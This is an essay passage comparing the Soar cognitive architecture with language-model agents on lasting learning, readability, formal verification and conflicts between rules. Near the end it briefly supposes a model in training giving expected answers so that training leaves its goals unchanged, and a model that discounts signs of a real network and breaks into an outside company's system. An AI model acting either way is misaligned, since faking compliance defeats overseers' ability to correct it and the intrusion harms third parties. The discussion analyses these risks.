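Most agents built on language models today do not use Soar. Ordinary software gives the model a memory, tools such as a web browser, and a loop that feeds the results of each action back in. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, a 2023 paper by Sumers, Yao and colleagues, drew on Soar and its relatives to describe such systems while they were still new. A rule in an early rule-based system gave a possible way to change a string of symbols, and a language model gives probabilities for many possible ways to continue a text. So the paper suggested that the controls researchers had developed for choosing among rules might also work for language models.

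In 2025 Wray, Kirk and Laird collected "cognitive design patterns", structures that recur in architectures from before the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. One simple pattern is a loop of observing, deciding and acting. They looked for the same patterns in language-model agents, and argued that one can predict weaknesses and likely subjects of future research from the patterns that are missing.

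This defence of Laird's work is more modest than the one built on STARS, and probably stronger. If engineers who start from language models keep adding memories and decision loops, then research on how to organise them was worth doing. But anyone can implement a design pattern without Soar's rules or its working memory. Training may also make some of the surrounding software unnecessary, as one would expect from Sutton's essay.

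How much an architecture can add depends on what language models still cannot do. In 2023, Laird, Wray and colleagues wrote in *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration* that language models lacked planning, decision-making and several kinds of reasoning that an agent needs, and that they did not learn anything lasting while in use.

The list is out of date on reasoning, as the proofs of VP ≠ VNP show. It is largely out of date on planning too. Even in Zhu and Simmons's kitchen experiments, GPT-4 on its own completed slicing tasks that took 28 steps on average.

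The point about lasting learning has held up best, though that depends on what counts as learning. A language-model agent can save notes and look them up later. Laird and colleagues accepted in 2023 that this changes its behaviour permanently, but argued that the network itself stays the same. Retraining on new material can change the network, but not while the agent is running, and repeated retraining may erase what it learned before. Soar, by contrast, can add a rule as soon as it has worked something out.

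### A memory trained on the agent's own experience

Laird and colleagues wanted Soar to have both kinds of learning. In STARS, the robot consults the language model as an outside source. Their 2023 proposal would instead put a transformer inside Soar as another long-term memory and train it on what the agent itself perceives, thinks and does.

Just as a language model learns to predict the next word, this memory would learn to predict the next changes in working memory, with every wave of changes serving as a training example. Its predictions would go into a separate part of working memory, where rules could use or ignore them. The agent could then notice when events departed from routine, or foresee the effects of an action that nobody had described to it. Episodic memory would still be needed, because it can retrieve exactly what the agent promised somebody last week, whereas the transformer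 could only predict what sort of promise the agent would make in that situation.

Such a memory would come closer to meeting Sutton's objection than anything in STARS, because the agent would acquire general knowledge from data without anyone writing it down. The proposal is frank about the obstacles:

- Transformers normally take in a sequence, but Soar's working memory is a graph, and many parts of it can change at once.
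- Training normally uses a large, fixed body of data and goes over the same material repeatedly. An agent has each experience once, and learning as it goes might make it forget earlier lessons.
- One agent may never have enough experience. Language models improve with more data, and people need years to learn complex skills.
- The network would have to keep up with the world in real time, both to learn and to answer.
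- Somebody may have to write the rules that tell the agent how to use its predictions, which would bring back some of the hand-coding.

As a fallback, the authors suggest something like sleep. A robot might work for eight hours with its network unchanged, then retrain the network overnight by replaying the day from episodic memory. They think this might be the better place to start. No title in Soar's *Publications* list, which runs into 2026, describes a memory of either kind, so the group has probably not built one yet, though titles are weak evidence.

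## Whether Soar agents are easier to understand and predict

People can read the rules of a Soar agent, whereas nobody could simply read what had changed in a neural network that a robot retrained every night. This readability is one of the usual arguments for symbolic AI. The argument tends to treat three claims as one: that people can find out why an agent acted, that they can foresee what it will do, and that they can prove it will always or never do a certain thing.

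A system can be easy to understand but hard to predict, or the reverse. The programmers of a chess engine can read every line of its code and still have no idea what it will play next. It may be provable that a lift's controller will never open the doors between floors, even though no passenger could understand its code.

Laird discussed explainability and transparency in an interview on the podcast AI and You. The show notes list both topics but don't give his position, so the case for Soar has to be based on how the program works.

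### What a developer can read

A Soar agent's reasons are the same symbols that drive its behaviour. For any decision, a developer can list the operators that rules proposed, the preferences for and against each one, and the rules that created those preferences. Every agent uses the same selection procedure, so the developer can then work out the choice by hand, unless Soar picked at random. Soar withdraws proposals and preferences when their grounds disappear, which Laird compares to "truth maintenance". The reasons a developer finds behind a choice therefore held when Soar made it.

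Actions are also fairly easy to trace. Substates can be several levels deep, but a command reaches the motors only through a buffer on the top state, which represents the agent's actual situation. A developer can therefore log or block commands in one place. After an accident, the developer can also step through the agent's episodic memory to see what it perceived beforehand. Those episodes record only the top state, so they omit the reasoning in substates.

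Names can mislead a reader, though. A rule that tests whether an object is "safe" sounds reassuring, but the meaning of "safe" depends entirely on how other rules use it. And most people who deal with a robot will never look at its rules. Laird's group seems to have recognised this. Soar's list of publications includes a 2019 paper by Preeti Ramaraj, Laird and others on using "transparency mechanisms" to help people build better mental models.

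### A safety rule against a learned value

Suppose a delivery robot finds something blocking a corridor. It can push the obstacle aside, drive around it or wait, and from past rewards it has learned to value these options at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. One of its rules rejects pushing anything it has labelled as a person, and this time it has correctly labelled the obstacle as a person.

Soar applies symbolic preferences before it considers numbers, so it would discard A even if A's learned value were 0.999. It then chooses between B and C. If the robot takes the highest-valued remaining action nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random, it drives around the person 95% of the time and waits the other 5%. A careful programmer would mark A as "prohibited" instead of "rejected", because another rule could override a rejection by marking the action as required.

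Now suppose the person is crouching and the camera software labels them as a box. The safety rule tests the label, so it doesn't fire. All three actions remain, and the robot pushes the person about 93% of the time. No impasse arises. The log will clearly show that the robot pushed because a box was in the way and pushing boxes usually works, but it will have recorded the person as the box.

The programmer could reverse the rule, so that the robot proposes pushing only when it has positively identified a light box. This would protect people whom the camera fails to recognise at all, but not a person it confidently mistakes for a box. Soar's design guarantees that the robot will not select A when a correct rule prohibits it and perception has supplied the facts that the rule tests. This guarantee is useful because nothing the robot learns about rewards can weaken it, but it applies to the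 labels that perception assigns, which may be wrong.

### Proofs about translated agents

Researchers outside Laird's group have tried to prove properties of Soar agents by model checking. A model checker is a program that examines every state a model can reach. It either confirms that a property holds or produces a sequence of steps that violates it.

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes a Soar agent that acts as copilot in a small passenger aircraft for cities. The agent prepares for take-off and landing and helps the pilot handle an unreliable sensor or an aborted landing. The human pilot makes the final decisions. A translator turns the agent's rules into a model for the model checker nuXmv. The translator collects all the variables in the rules and lists the possible values of each symbolic one. The conditions of a Soar rule become the conditions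 under which the model changes state, and the rule's actions become the variables' new values.

This suits a copilot, whose work has a fixed vocabulary, but it would suit Rosie less well, because a teacher might introduce new words. The number of possible states also grows quickly with the number of facts. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow 2³⁰ combinations, which is over a billion. Model checkers can avoid going through these one at a time, but very large numbers of states remain a problem.

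The proof also applies only to the translated model. If the translator treats parallel rules or withdrawn preferences differently from Soar, a property may hold in the model and fail in the agent. The same limitation applies to *Formal Assurance for Cognitive Architecture Based Autonomous Agent*, which translates Soar agents into models for another checker, UPPAAL. Some other symbolic agents avoid this problem. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) favours agents written in GWENDOLEN, a language that represents beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly. GWENDOLEN's checker tests the code that the agent will run.

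This checker could establish, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal, but a robot with a faulty position sensor could believe that while in the wrong building.

Adding probabilities is one way to account for such errors. The *Schedule* (2026) for NFM 2026, NASA's symposium on formal methods, lists a May talk by Parth Ganeriwala and eight colleagues about a framework for translating Soar models into PRISM, a probabilistic checker. PRISM works with states and the probabilities of moving between them, and can calculate how likely a model is to reach a particular state.

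The delivery robot shows why this could be useful. Suppose, for illustration, that its camera mistakes one person in 100 for a box. The chance that it pushes someone in a given encounter is then 0.01 × 0.933, or about 0.0093. If the errors are independent, the chance that it pushes at least one person in 100 encounters is 1 − (1 − 0.0093)¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. A proof that took the labels as given would have shown only that the robot never pushes anything labelled as a person, which doesn't rule out pushing a person labelled as a box. But the calculation depends on the camera's error rate, which somebody has to measure and which may be different in poor light.

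Ganeriwala and colleagues' work is part of MATRICS (*Modeling and Analysis Toolkit for Realizable Intrinsic Cognitive Security*), a DARPA-funded project on mixed reality, in which a headset adds virtual objects to the user's view. An attacker might overwhelm the user with false alarms or clutter the display. DARPA's programme seeks mathematical guarantees that a system's design limits such attacks, which requires models of how people behave. The Soar models therefore probably represent distractible human users. If so, the work is evidence that researchers can put Soar's reasoning into a probabilistic checker, but only indirect evidence about robots or simulated pilots.

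### When no action satisfies every rule

An agent may be unable to obey all of its rules, even if they are correct and verified. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, consider an agent that commands an uncrewed naval ship. They argue that training and rule design cannot remove all such conflicts in advance, and ask what an agent would need to know to resolve them as people would expect.

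In one scenario the ship has urgent orders to return to base. When it is 20 nautical miles from port, it learns that a sailor fell overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles and still reach port, and searching also uses fuel. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the researchers compared policies that weighed the rescue against the return differently. Some of the policies looked like sensible compromises but sometimes made the ship turn for home after it had spotted the sailor. Most people would find this appalling, because they think rescuers have a duty to save someone they have seen in the water. A policy that gave up the search when fuel ran low, but never abandoned a sailor once spotted, achieved nearly the same results.

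In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the naval ship can reach only one in time. Ranking its orders by importance doesn't help it choose, because all four attacks fall under the same order. The researchers simulated three strategies, again 1,000 times. The naval ship went to the nearest attack, to the ship with the highest ransom, or to the ship with the highest ransom multiplied by the chance of arriving in time. The third strategy did best. For example, it favors a ship with a $2 million ransom and a 70% chance of being reached in time, an expected saving of $1.4 million, over one with a $4 million ransom and a 20% chance, an expected saving of $0.8 million.

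That strategy did worse when two of the merchant ships had water cannons and the agent ignored its command's memo about them, because the agent might go to help a ship that could defend itself. Jones and colleagues derive seven kinds of knowledge from cases like these.

| Knowledge the agent needs | Example from the naval scenarios |
|---|---|
| Constraints and ways to frame them | Treating the duty to stop pirates as a matter of costs and benefits when the ship cannot fulfil it everywhere |
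| Expressive preferences | Giving the rescue more weight once the sailor is in sight |
| Possible uses of actions | Sending a drone meant for tracking lifeboats to mark a drifting object |
| An up-to-date model of the situation | Revising the odds after the memo about water cannons |
| Quality of information | Trusting a memo from command over a social media post |
| Usefulness of a strategy | Seeing that a ranking of orders cannot decide between four cases of one order |
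| Structure of the conflict | Recognising that the problem is a shortage of time |

They found that none of the ten earlier approaches they compared covers all seven, and none fully covers either of the last two. They simulated the scenarios in Python and did not report a Soar agent that resolves the conflicts. Their requirements apply to any agent, symbolic or not. They also relied on their own sense of what people would expect, without asking anyone.

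Soar's preferences could express the rescue policy quite naturally. One rule would reject returning to base while the sailor is in sight, and numeric values could decide the other choices. For the four pirate attacks, a rule to answer an attack would support all four options equally. Soar would reach a tie, and it would need the knowledge in the table to break the tie in a substate.

Predictability has a drawback, however. Jones and colleagues want an agent that can reconsider how it understands a problem, and even treat a duty as a burden. Such an agent might behave much more sensibly in a crisis, but proving that it always carries out a particular order would also prove that it cannot make this kind of exception.

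### Many rules, new rules and an opaque adviser

A person can understand each of TacAir-Soar's more than 8,000 rules and still fail to foresee what they do together. In the delivery robot, one rule might reject pushing a person, another might reject driving around them on a wet floor, and a third might reject waiting because a delivery is late. Each rule makes sense, but together they leave the robot with no permitted action. Among 8,000 rules there are about 32 million pairs, and checking every pair would still miss this conflict because it involves three rules.

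Soar's defenders can reply that the rules interact only through working memory and preferences, so a developer knows where to look for problems. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* describes a formal approach to checking rules in combination, using UPPAAL and requirements from pilots' training manuals. Formal checking seems the right kind of answer, but no published proof appears to cover an agent as large as TacAir-Soar. Developers of such agents have to rely mainly on testing, as people who train neural networks do.

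Learning raises a different worry, that the agent's rules may change after a developer has verified them. Chunking is less of a concern, because it mostly makes the agent faster at what it would have done anyway. Reinforcement learning can make the delivery robot prefer waiting to driving around, but it cannot make the robot choose an action that a rule prohibits. New instructions from a teacher are harder to deal with, because they can lead to behaviour that nobody considered when checking the agent. Developers could have the agent learn before deployment, then freeze its rules and verify them. There is no comparably good reply yet for an agent that has to keep learning new tasks after deployment.

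Adding a language model to a Soar agent brings back reasoning that nobody can read. In STARS, a developer can see which goal GPT-3 suggested for a mug, which checks the goal passed and whether a person approved it, but Soar's log doesn't show why GPT-3 suggested it. The best reply is that the language model only advises, and that the robot stops consulting it once it has learned a task. The opaque part is therefore confined to the teaching stage, when a person can reject the model's suggestions.

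This reply depends on a person paying attention, and people who have said yes thirty times may stop reading the question. It also fails for an agent that consults a language model at every step. When a language model writes Soar rules, as in the water-jug experiments, people can at least read the rules before running them. Yuan and colleagues describe Soar's rules as a foundation for interpretable decision-making. But if a model writes thousands of rules, the developer faces the same difficulty as with TacAir-Soar, and no human author can explain what a rule was for.

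### What people can find out about trained networks

Researchers have learned to trace some of what happens inside a neural network, so it would be unfair to treat such networks as completely opaque when comparing them with Soar. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway through the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the method children learn at school, which involves carrying the 1.

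So people could find out how the network worked, but they could not assume that its own explanation was accurate. Soar has an advantage because its log records the steps that produced the decision. The log is also complete, whereas researchers have traced only parts of what large networks do.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can learn a lot from reading it. If a model in training wrote that it would give the expected answer so that training would not change its goals, developers would have a useful warning of something they might not have thought to test for. It would also be a reason for concern, because such a consideration would appear in a Soar agent only if a person or some other source had supplied the elements of it.

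A trained model can also do things its makers did not expect. Suppose testers tell a model that it is attacking a simulated network, but have connected it to the internet by mistake. The model might discount signs that its surroundings are real and break into an outside company's system.

A Soar agent could make much the same mistake. If its working memory contained "this is a simulation", a rule against attacking real systems would not fire, just as the delivery robot's safety rule did not fire for a box. The agent might even do worse, because it would overlook evidence that it was not in a simulation unless it had rules for recognising that evidence. However, its developers could list in advance every rule that proposes sending something over the network, whereas no such list exists for a trained neural network.

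Formal checking is no longer limited to symbolic agents. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses PRISM to apply probabilistic model checking to text that language models produce. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a simplified model of how a network generates a sequence piece by piece. Every path ends in success, an invalid output, a cut-off or a region of low probability, and PRISM calculates the chance of each. In one case study, the method reports the share of test inputs for which the network produces a chemically valid molecule with at least a given probability. This result is narrower than a proof that covers every state of an agent, and it covers the network's outputs but not the reasons for them. However, it is calculated for a trained network, and like the proofs about Soar, it depends on a simplified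 model.

Nobody appears to have compared a Soar agent and an end-to-end model on the same task to see which one people can predict better. Zhu and Simmons's kitchen experiments measured success, steps and cost. Researchers could test predictability directly by letting people study each agent's rules or written reasoning, asking them what it will do in situations new to both them and the agent, and counting how often they are right. The agents would need to have similar ability, because a Soar agent that does much less will be easier to predict for that reason alone. Finding such a pair may be the main obstacle.
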